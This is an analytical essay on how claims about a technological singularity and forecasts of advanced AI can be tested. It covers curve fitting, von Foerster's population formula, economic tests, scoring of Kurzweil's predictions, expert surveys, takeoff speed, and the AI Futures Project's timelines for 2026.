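*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) classifies people's reasons for believing in things that are both weighty and unseen, such as religious miracles. A rationalist believes because of a proof or a strong argument from accepted premises, and an empiricist because of observations. The paper finds neither kind of support for the singularity and concludes that its believers are fideists, people who believe on faith. It adds that even religious thinkers such as Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz regarded fideism as little better than wishful thinking.

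If they are right, present evidence doesn't justify believing that the singularity will happen, but it still could.

Vinge replied that proof is the wrong standard. He argued that pure reasoning from premises that are certain achieves little outside mathematics, and that nobody can run an experiment on the future. People who have to plan anyway can work with several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is happening. One sign he proposed is a machine that passes a demanding Turing test while working much faster than a person.

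An argument can support some degree of belief in the singularity without proving it. If the argument has five independent premises and each is 80 percent likely, the probability that all five are true is about 33 percent. That is too high to dismiss, but it doesn't justify announcing a date. Bringsjord and Bringsjord are right that anyone who treats such an argument as settled is relying on faith, but this isn't true of someone who believes it only to the degree the premises support.

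### Opposite conclusions from the same milestones

Evidence can also fail to test a claim when people select it, or decide how to interpret it, after they know what they want to find. Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to the same turning points that Kurzweil fitted with an exponential, which shows how much room the data can leave for interpretation.

The curves they preferred look almost identical in their early stages. Sandberg writes the S-shaped, or logistic, curve as

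dX/dt = r(K − X)X

where K is the upper limit and r sets the speed. While X is small, K − X is nearly equal to K, so growth is nearly exponential. The limit matters only later. The table compares a quantity that doubles every period with a logistic curve that starts out growing at the same rate but has a limit of 1,000.

| Period | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
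| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five periods the curves differ by only 3 percent, which is too small to detect in any list of historical turning points. By the tenth, the logistic curve is about halfway to its limit, K, which is where Modis places the present, and the exponential is twice as high. After that, the logistic curve levels off while the exponential keeps rising. Data from the early part of a curve can't show which kind it is, and nobody knows the value of K.

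A further problem with Modis's measure is that the result depends on which events the compilers thought worth including. According to Sandberg, Modis assumed that the jump in complexity at each turning point was inversely proportional to the time until the next one, so complexity on his chart rises quickly wherever the listed events are close together. Modis later published a critique of Kurzweil's version that questioned the independence of the data, Kurzweil's method, and the assumption that technology is accelerating at all.

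People also remember recent events better and find them more dramatic. This alone can produce an apparent singularity. Suppose a historian lists the most important events that come to mind, and they happened 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each a tenth of the one before. If the pattern continues, the next gaps are 9 years, 0.9 years and so on, which add up to exactly ten years, so the gaps shrink to nothing today. A historian living in the year 1000 or 1500 with the same habits of memory would have found a singularity in their own time.

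This can be checked without a new theory, using lists compiled in earlier centuries. If the acceleration is real, those lists should show a singularity in the future. If memory produces it, each list should place the singularity at about the year its author was writing.

Sandberg's survey includes an extreme case, a formula by the astronomer Gerald Hawkins for "mindsteps", or fundamental changes in how people think. The formula is based on five data points and makes each gap between steps a quarter of the one before. It gives steps in about 6100 BCE, 11 CE, 1543, 1926, late 2021 and late 2045, and reaches its limit in 2053. Hawkins didn't say in advance what would count as a mindstep, so matching the 2021 step to the release of ChatGPT, about a year later, would be weak evidence for the formula.

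Other researchers in the survey used similar methods and got quite different dates. An analysis of economic crises pointed to a singularity around 2080. An analysis of discoveries in physics put the midpoint of progress in 1925, which would mean that the turning point passed long ago. Sandberg warns that people who expect a certain kind of singularity are more likely to fit curves that have one. He thinks such data probably can't support or refute an intelligence explosion, because that would depend on a process that may not have begun.

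### The population curve that reached its date

Von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot gave a definite quantity, an equation and a date. They reasoned that animals compete as they become more crowded, which slows their growth, but that people communicate and cooperate. A larger human population might therefore grow faster per head. Fitting this idea to 24 historical estimates gave

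N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

where N is the number of people. In this model, the doubling time is always about 0.445 times the number of years left. As Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, explains, population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and by von Foerster's calculations it would double every five years by 2016.

The table compares the formula with actual population, in billions, and gives the yearly growth rate that the formula requires.

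| Year | Formula | Actual | Growth rate required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% |

Sandberg dates the formula's failure to around 1970, but the historian Alan MacEachern, writing in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says that its predictions remained remarkably accurate until about 1993. Both dates are reasonable, because the first refers to the population's growth rate and the second to its size. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 percent and fell below what the formula required during the 1970s. But the population had been above the formula's curve, so the curve took another two decades to overtake it.

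Observers who watched only total population long thought the prediction was holding. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*, more than ten years after growth had begun to fall behind. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. A test of runaway growth should therefore check whether the growth rate is still rising, because a large total can keep matching the prediction for years after the rate stops rising.

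Critics could find a flaw in the formula without waiting for data. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reproduces part of a report from *Science*, mentions the demographers' objection that a population can't double in less time than a pregnancy takes. Under the formula, the doubling time falls below nine months in early March 2025, so the curve had to fail by then. Ord's floor on the time one round of self-improvement takes is the same kind of limit.

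The public health expert Harold Dorn went further in 1962 and predicted that the forecast would set a record for how quickly it proved unreliable. The forecast outlasted his prediction by some thirty years. Dorn's claim was also specific enough to test, and he was right that the forecast would fail but wrong about how quickly.

The paper's margin of error, 5.5 years either way, also gave a false impression of precision. It covers errors in fitting this particular curve, not the possibility that the curve is wrong. *End of the world in 2026?*, a page with an interactive version of the model, points out that an exponent of 1.17 with doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well, so a believer could have kept the prediction of a singularity by postponing it about 74 years.

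By October 2026 the population was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation that failed did leave out this possibility, but the 1960 paper ended by urging people to have fewer children. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to project a fixed rule onto a system that can adapt.

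Some researchers tried to rescue the underlying theory. According to Sandberg, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen suggested that parents had switched from having many children to investing more in each one, so technology could keep accelerating while population growth slowed. This revision is fair only if it leads to a new prediction that could fail, such as faster growth in output per person. Roodman found steady growth of 1.7 percent a year in the United States since 1820, which doesn't support that prediction. Sergei Kapitza added a limit on how fast people can reproduce, which removed the singularity and put the turning point of population growth in 2000. Sandberg cites a report that Kapitza published in 2006, six years after that turning point.

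Slashdot quotes the economist Javier Birchenall on "the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". His warning applies to forecasts of computing too, but the failure of the population curve is not direct evidence about machines. AI systems don't reproduce biologically, so their number can double as fast as someone can pay for chips.

### Economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposes tests that don't depend on a date. He asks whether growth in computing and AI is about to make the whole economy's growth keep accelerating. If so, economic statistics should show signs beforehand, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of national income going to capital as machines replace workers. Information technology should make up a growing part of that capital, and consumers should spend a growing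 share of their money on the goods that computing makes cheaper.

Everything depends on how easily information can replace other things. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model, when the price of information falls relative to the price of everything else, the ratio of spending on the two changes in proportion to

(relative price)^(1 − σ)

Suppose people spend 5 percent of their money on information, and its relative price halves ten times. If σ is 1.5, that share rises to about 63 percent. Computing then accounts for most of the economy, so its rapid progress drives overall growth. If σ is 0.5, the share falls to about 0.2 percent. People then have almost unlimited computing, but they spend nearly all their money on housing, food and care, and the economy grows only as fast as those sectors do.

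Most of Nordhaus's tests came out against a singularity, and he concluded that it was not near. They are good tests because they could have supported one, and because they use statistics that government agencies already publish. A serious limitation is that his data predate the spread of large language models. The surge in AI investment in 2025 would raise the share of information technology in the capital stock, but on its own the surge shows only that companies expect a return. Faster productivity growth across the economy would be much stronger evidence of a singularity.

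His tests concern accelerating growth, so they could miss other kinds of dominance. For example, AI systems might eventually make most important decisions in an economy that kept growing at 2 percent a year.

### A metric that can't give a low score

In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) set out to replace opinions about how close the singularity is with an objective measure. They divide general intelligence into nine classes of ability, including learning, creativity and the initiative to find interesting problems. They take seven milestones, such as Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997 and Watson's on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and estimate how strongly each one supports each class. They combine these estimates using Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The average for the nine classes is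 83 percent, which they give as the probability that general AI will be achieved.

The calculation is objective, but its inputs are Lara and colleagues' own subjective probabilities. They assign 50 percent to anything possible in principle, up to 75 percent to something a working system has shown to be feasible, and more if the system has completely solved the problem.

The scale also can't register evidence against the claim. A milestone can raise a class above 50 percent or leave it unchanged, but nothing can lower it. If AI research had produced nothing since the 1950s, every class and the final score would still be 50 percent.

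Averaging the classes is also questionable. Two of them have no supporting milestones and remain at 50 percent, and a third reaches only 60. If general AI needs all nine abilities and they are independent, the right method is to multiply their probabilities, which gives 14 percent instead of 83. The abilities probably aren't independent, so the result would be somewhat higher with the same class estimates, but the choice between averaging and multiplying matters more than any of the seven milestones.

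The score would also rise easily. Two more milestones rated at 75 percent in each of the three weakest classes would raise it to 96 percent. The method treats each milestone as independent evidence, even though AlphaGo and AlphaZero came from the same company and used related techniques.

Lara and colleagues call their calculation a first experiment and say that it can't provide a date. It also doesn't measure dominance, because even a sound estimate that general AI will someday exist wouldn't show how much of the world's thinking that AI would do.

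### A version definite enough to reject

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad treats the claim as meaningful and probably false. He rejects the version in which artificial agents learn to improve their own intelligence, this intelligence then grows at an accelerating rate, and the agents quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this requires growth that the scientific evidence makes implausible. Defenders therefore need strong evidence, which he thinks Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom haven't provided.

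Thorstad gives several reasons. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. One slow step can hold up a process even if all the others speed up. Physical limits and scarce resources eventually stop any kind of growth. Enormous increases in computing power have often produced only modest improvements in what computers can do.

Walsh argues that AI systems often improve quickly at first and then run into great difficulty, so a self-improving system might make smaller and smaller gains until it levelled off. He also distinguishes getting better at a task from getting better at learning. Chalmers had thought that people who built a human-level AI by machine learning would probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. Walsh objects that better speech recognition hadn't led to better learning algorithms, and that human researchers had improved the algorithms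 through hard work. However, he was describing the systems of 2016, and his objection is much weaker for systems that can write programs or propose experiments, which those couldn't do.

Walsh's conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. He expected AI to surpass people within thirty or forty years and doubted only that runaway growth in its intelligence would follow.

Good data support the argument that ideas get harder to find, but the same data can also support the other side. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists reported in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that maintaining the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of transistors doubled about twenty times over that period, so each doubling needed roughly 15 percent more researchers than the one before.

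With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of chip power would therefore take 15 percent longer than the last. If the first took two years, the eleventh would take about eight. Now suppose machines do all the research, and each doubling lets the same budget run twice as many of them. Ideas still get harder to find at the same rate, with each doubling taking 15 percent more work than the last. But the workforce also doubles each time, so each doubling takes only about 58 percent as long as the last. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.15 years, 0.66 years and so on, and infinitely many of them would fit into 4.7 years.

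This reply works only if machines can do all the research, which brings back Thorstad's point about slow steps. Chip researchers have to build factories and run physical experiments. If those account for a tenth of the time and no number of machines can shorten them, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Defenders and Thorstad would each have to support their view of whether machines can shorten these steps.

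Their disagreement can therefore be tested without defining superintelligence. As machines take over more of the research, the time between successive doublings should shrink if the feedback is stronger than the difficulty and grow if it is weaker. The test has to hold spending constant or adjust for it, because a company can also shorten the interval by hiring more people and buying more machines.

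## Reading forecasts of advanced AI that use the word or replaced it

### One date for many events

The public has usually encountered the singularity as a predicted date. In 1993, Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He knew from the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been making the same claim for about thirty years. A deadline of "thirty years from now" can always be pushed back, so Vinge named specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. It didn't come before 2005, and 2030 is four years away.

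Vinge based the forecast on hardware, since three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence needed better computers. Nobody knew how much better they had to be. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. That estimate nearly matches Vinge's range, though he doesn't say he based his range on it. Some participants thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, and others thought they might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every 18 months, a thousandfold gap would close by about 2007 and a ten-billionfold gap by about 2042.

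Vinge and Kurzweil tied many other predictions to the date when machines would surpass people. Vinge expected mass unemployment and a runaway beyond human control, possibly followed by extinction or, if things went very well, lives as long as people could make the universe last. Kurzweil added an end to pollution and poverty, blood-cell-sized robots that repair the body, and virtual reality for all the senses. They encouraged readers who accepted the trend in chips to accept all of this on the same schedule, though much of it depends on medicine, chemistry or politics. Combining these predictions also made "when will machines pass people?" the standard question, though there may be no single such year.

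Kurzweil's set of forecasts has had mixed results so far. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 calculations per second around the end of the decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2020, but by his own chart it still bought only about a seventy-fifth as much in 2023. He expected biotechnology to overcome most major diseases in the 2010s, which it didn't. He expected tabletop machines that make almost anything from cheap raw materials to arrive in the 2020s, but nobody sells one. His forecast of human-level AI by the end of the 2020s looks much more plausible now than when he made it, even though the brain models he thought would produce it don't exist.

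### How Kurzweil's predictions turned out

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the worlds of 2009 and 2019 in enough detail for others to score. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the 2009 material into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, also rated them. In 2020, 34 volunteers did the same for 105 statements about 2019.

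Kurzweil graded his own predictions in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. *More on technological forecasting accuracy* gives his tally for 147 predictions, of which he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives another of his tallies, in which he rated 89 of 108 predictions entirely correct and 13 essentially correct.

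| Who judged | Year described | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 108 | 94% | Not given |
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

Some of the gap comes from how the predictions were counted. The same chapter yielded 108, 147 or 172 predictions, depending on who divided it up. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, though the second had taken no foresight. Predictions can also depend on one another, so a single mistake about hardware may be counted as a dozen failures.

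Charitable grading explains more of the gap. *More on technological forecasting accuracy* reports a similar self-review, in which a futurist found 88 percent of his own group's forecasts correct or essentially correct, almost exactly Kurzweil's figure. People who grade their own forecasts are probably generous in similar ways. Armstrong's volunteers may have erred in the other direction, by being stricter about wording or not knowing about products that did exist. But The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp of *Forbes* also found most of the 2009 predictions wrong, and ignorance alone probably can't explain a gap as large as the one between 86 and 42 percent. As *Futurist predictions* points out, people still repeat the 86 percent figure. One of them is Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil.

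Armstrong considers even 30 percent, let alone 42 percent, much better than chance because many of the statements were specific and surprising in 1999. That seems right, but nobody has a base rate for such statements or has scored a rival forecaster's list from the same year in the same way. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster who assesses himself very badly.

The 2019 results are worse. Five statements received only "false" ratings from the volunteers, and all five were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with projected three-dimensional images. The statement they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Next was a prediction that people would protect their privacy with strong encryption while databases recorded almost every move they made, which was far from obvious in 1999.

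Kurzweil may be right about the events and wrong about the timing, but no single correction to his dates seems to work as a general rule. His errors aren't all in the same direction or of the same size. Virtual reality and nanotechnology have lagged badly, while software has done much better. If he were always about ten years early, his statements about 2019 should mostly be true in 2029, and the forecast he made in 2005 for 2045 would move to 2055. If everything took twice as long as he expects, those dates would be 2039 and 2085.

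His remaining dates also test different things.

| Date | What Kurzweil expects | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | AI passes a demanding Turing test | Human-level performance in written conversation |
| 2030s | The nonbiological part of people's minds predominates | The dominance threshold, measured inside enhanced minds |
| 2045 | People merged with AI have multiplied their intelligence millions of times, and unenhanced people can't follow technical progress | Accelerating change, with merger added |

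The 2029 date is the easiest to check. In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $10,000 each on it. Under their rules, three judges each interview a computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as human as two of the three people. A machine that passed would show that Kurzweil had correctly predicted something very difficult thirty years ahead, but not that machines were improving themselves or that most thinking had moved out of human brains.

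### Why researchers stopped using the word

In the questions and answers for Kurzweil's 2005 book, an interviewer tells him that overcoming disease, pollution and poverty sounds like "a utopian vision". He replies that technology can also do harm, and that a terrorist could use the same biotechnology to engineer a deadly virus. He had asked the US Congress for a crash program to defend against that. The common picture of him as foreseeing only good outcomes is therefore unfair, though people remembered those outcomes more than his warnings.

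*Apocalyptic AI* (2010), by the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci, is the most careful reading of these forecasts as religious. Geraci compares popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In both, the present world is a place of limits and decay, a new one is about to arrive, and people will enter it in new and better bodies. The ancient writers thought God guaranteed this outcome, while Moravec and Kurzweil think evolution does. Geraci also thinks these promises win prestige and money for robotics.

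A forecast that resembles religion can still be true, but the resemblance suggests some biases to look for, and one is easy to test. If hope for personal rescue drives the dates, forecasters should tend to predict that advanced AI will arrive near the end of their own expected lives. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked a collection of AI predictions for this tendency in 2012 and didn't find it. But more than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast, regardless of when it was made, so forecasters seem to have chosen that interval more by habit than by calculation.

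Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) later returned to Kurzweil's predictions in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treating them as one of five case studies. The others include the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched AI research and the objections of the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. This approach is better than treating Kurzweil as a prophet or a crank, because it examines what kind of claim he made and what he based it on.

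In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" because people had used it in too many senses, most of them unrelated to his argument, and because it had picked up "techno-utopian connotations". Many readers associated the word with living forever, and he had an obvious reason to avoid that association in a book about how advanced AI could destroy humanity. He wrote about an intelligence explosion and superintelligence instead.

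The organization most closely tied to the word "singularity" dropped it in January 2013, when the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors had founded the institute in 2000, at first to bring about superhuman AI sooner. Within a few years he had concluded that such an AI would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to the question of how to make one safe. The institute said it changed its name because it had just sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University and had agreed to the change so that people wouldn't confuse the two organizations. Embarrassment about religion may also have played some part.

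Singularity University and the institute had become quite different organizations. The university charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training in exponential technologies, according to IEEE Spectrum. The institute published papers on how an agent that rewrites its own code could keep its original goals.

Its best-known critic was Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who explained in 2012 why he wouldn't recommend donating to the institute. He thought it had few impressive achievements or endorsements, that its case for danger had too many weak steps, and that it neglected the possibility of AI that works as a tool, giving answers without acting on them. Other critics thought its mathematics had little to do with any system that engineers were likely to build. In 2020 the institute announced that a line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, which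 supported part of this criticism.

The institute's supporters can fairly answer that it worked on the control of superhuman AI for more than a decade when almost no university did. Good had raised this problem in his proviso, which writers kept leaving out when they quoted him. By 2016 Karnofsky had said publicly that he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation he then ran, gave the institute $3.75 million. There is much stronger evidence that the institute recognized the problem early than that it was good at solving it.

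### What surveys ask instead

Surveys of AI researchers describe a capability instead of using the word "singularity". Most call it high-level or human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but the abbreviation has referred to at least three different thresholds.

| Survey | What machines have to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most human professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
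| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2058 |
| 2019 | Over 90 percent of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| 2022 | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | As in 2016 | 2047 |

The 2016 and 2019 figures come from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports no significant difference between them. That is odd, because 90 percent of tasks is a much lower threshold than all tasks and should have produced an earlier date. People who answered in both years moved their collective date from 2062 to 2076.

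In the largest of these surveys, from October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that some participants were asked when HLMI would arrive, while others were asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their answers gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

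The 69-year difference is hard to defend, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the question included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so deployment shouldn't have affected the answers. A likelier explanation is that this group first had to consider particular jobs, including one that they expected to be among the last to be automated. People who have just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably name a later year than people thinking about tasks in general.

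The survey also asked some researchers for the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and others for the chance 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. People tend to give later forecasts when the survey supplies the years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three numbers and averaged the curves. The year 2047 is when the average curve crosses 50 percent, which isn't quite the same as the median researcher's forecast.

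The surveys still show that opinion moved, even though the wording of a question affects the dates people give. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast from one identically worded question moved thirteen years earlier, and the forecast for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. But a headline that gives 2047 as the year when "experts expect AI to surpass humans" depends on which question the experts happened to get. Other methods give earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the central estimates of prediction markets, and of models based on trends in computing, in the 2030s.

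HLMI is closer to dominance than most other terms that replaced "singularity". Machines that did every task better and more cheaply than human workers would dominate in performance, but their share of the world's work would depend on how many of them people had built. The survey definition doesn't address who would control them.

### Transformative AI and the speed of takeoff

In 2016 Karnofsky proposed a different replacement, "transformative AI", which he defined as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Using this definition doesn't require deciding whether a machine is really intelligent or whose intelligence to compare it with. A highly intelligent machine that nobody used would not qualify, but a collection of narrow systems could if together they changed the world enough.

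The drawback is that a revolution is easiest to recognize afterwards. When the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast transformative AI for Open Philanthropy in 2020, she therefore defined it more precisely as AI that could raise the growth of world output to 20 or 30 percent a year, roughly a doubling every three years. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she brought it forward to about 2040. She estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system, starting from Carlsmith's work on the brain, and then projected when someone could afford it. Her forecast didn't use the word "singularity", but like Kurzweil's it relied heavily on comparing brains with computers and on falling hardware prices.

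"Takeoff speed" is how quickly machines go from some level of ability to something far beyond it. A forecast that gives a single date doesn't separate this from the question of when they reach the first level. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or longer. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested a test that uses only economic statistics, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff by this test would mean growth of about 19 percent a year, the fastest in history, so two people who both expect a slow takeoff may expect very different decades.

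Forecasters can estimate the odds of faster AI progress without defining superintelligence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether the next few years could fit six years of advances, like those from 2018 to 2024, into two. Experts in AI forecasting gave this a median chance of 20 percent, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting on general questions, gave it 8 percent. The figure (presumably the superforecasters') rose to 18 percent for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Even then, most of them expected something else to hold progress back. One possibility the report mentions is the long time it takes to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model.

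### Three feedback loops in place of one explosion

In Good's argument, a machine designs a better machine, but Good doesn't specify which part improves. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organization Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) divide this loop into three. AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and work with robots to produce more chips, which includes mining the materials and building the factories.

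Training a new leading model takes about three months, while fitting new technology into chip factories and producing a useful stock of chips takes many months, and building a factory takes years. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the software work first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies' own staff can supply the data needed to automate it. Chip design depends more on knowledge that specialists pass on to apprentices, and factory work needs robots, which have improved slowly.

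This gives three possible explosions. In a software explosion, better programs alone are enough. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI to improve chip technology, and a full-stack explosion needs all three loops. If the software loop stalls, one of the other two explosions could still happen later, though less suddenly. Showing that software can't improve itself indefinitely therefore rules out only a software explosion.

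A loop speeds up if each doubling of accumulated research effort more than doubles output. Let r be the number of times output doubles for each doubling of effort. Once AI does all the research, and the amount of research grows in proportion to the quality of the software, each doubling of output takes about 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
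|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long |

For software, Davidson and colleagues report a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The range covers both a feedback loop that stalls almost at once and one with runaway acceleration. At 1.2, progress accelerates gradually. If the first doubling took six months, the seventh would take three months, which is about as long as it takes to train a new model. After that, progress could keep speeding up only if AI also shortened training.

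They give the software loop about an even chance of accelerating by itself, software and chip technology together about 75 percent, and all three loops about 90 percent. These odds leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. The figure for all three loops is the highest because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in robot design pushes growth toward acceleration. This argument is simple and fairly convincing, but it concerns the loop that would start last and run slowest.

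They also estimate how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. Better software might multiply effective computing by about 10^13, better chips by a further 10^6, and more chips by 10^5, or by 10^14 if people captured all the sun's energy from space. A thousandfold gain has recently corresponded to one step like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so software alone would be worth about four such steps. Four steps sounds much less overwhelming than 10^13, but it would still be a large advance on systems that already prove famous conjectures.

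The division also matters politically. Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion would most likely start in the United States and concentrate power in whoever owned the chips and algorithms. If chip technology had to improve as well, countries in the supply chain, such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands, would also have influence. They think a full-stack explosion would favor places with a strong industrial base and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states.

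They call any threshold for how fast progress must be to count as an explosion "fairly arbitrary" and deliberately don't set one. They do suggest measuring the handover from people to AI by comparing how much progress speeds up when a company adds 1 percent more human researchers with how much it speeds up when the company adds 1 percent more AI ones. The handover starts when the AI effect exceeds a tenth of the human effect and ends when it exceeds nine tenths of it. If 1 percent more people would speed research up by 0.5 percent, the handover starts when 1 percent more AI systems speed it up by 0.05 percent and ends at 0.45 percent. The end point is close to parity between people and AI in AI research, and a company could estimate it. They think the handover might take months or decades.

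### The forecasts of late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when AI will reach a series of narrower milestones and revises the dates every few months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses the Automated Coder, the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028.

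Much of that change came from two revised assumptions. He now expected the length of coding task that AI can handle to double every four months instead of every five and a half, which shortens the forecast by 15 months for every ten doublings still to go. Impressed by a new model, he also reduced the length of task that AI would need to handle with 80 percent reliability from three years to one. At four months per doubling, this brings the date forward by about six months. The faster trend is evidence about AI, but the shorter task length is a judgment about what it takes to replace an engineer, so a reader could accept one without the other.

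In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. It arrives roughly when a company would rather keep its AI and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of happening before 2029.

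An estimate by the evaluation group METR changed their minds most. They took it to imply that AI is already making one company's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They then tried several ways of projecting this forward.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
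| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid 2028 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share much of their data, and a good deal of it comes from one company's account of itself. Lifland and colleagues' model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup this large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive they used. They got the earliest date, February 2027, by keeping only the few runs that had matched the speedup. They say that the model was wrong and that they don't yet know why. When they also required the runs to match the slower pace of May 2026, the date moved later. However, three of the four methods in the table leave out any further speedup from automation, which if anything makes their dates too late.

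The group's record is better than most, and its errors have gone both ways. *AI 2027* showed AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which would put that takeoff between late 2027 and mid 2029. By July, more data had raised the figure to about 75 percent, which would put the takeoff between August 2027 and the end of 2028, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025. The scenario was somewhat too fast, while the group's forecasts of August 2026 now look too slow.

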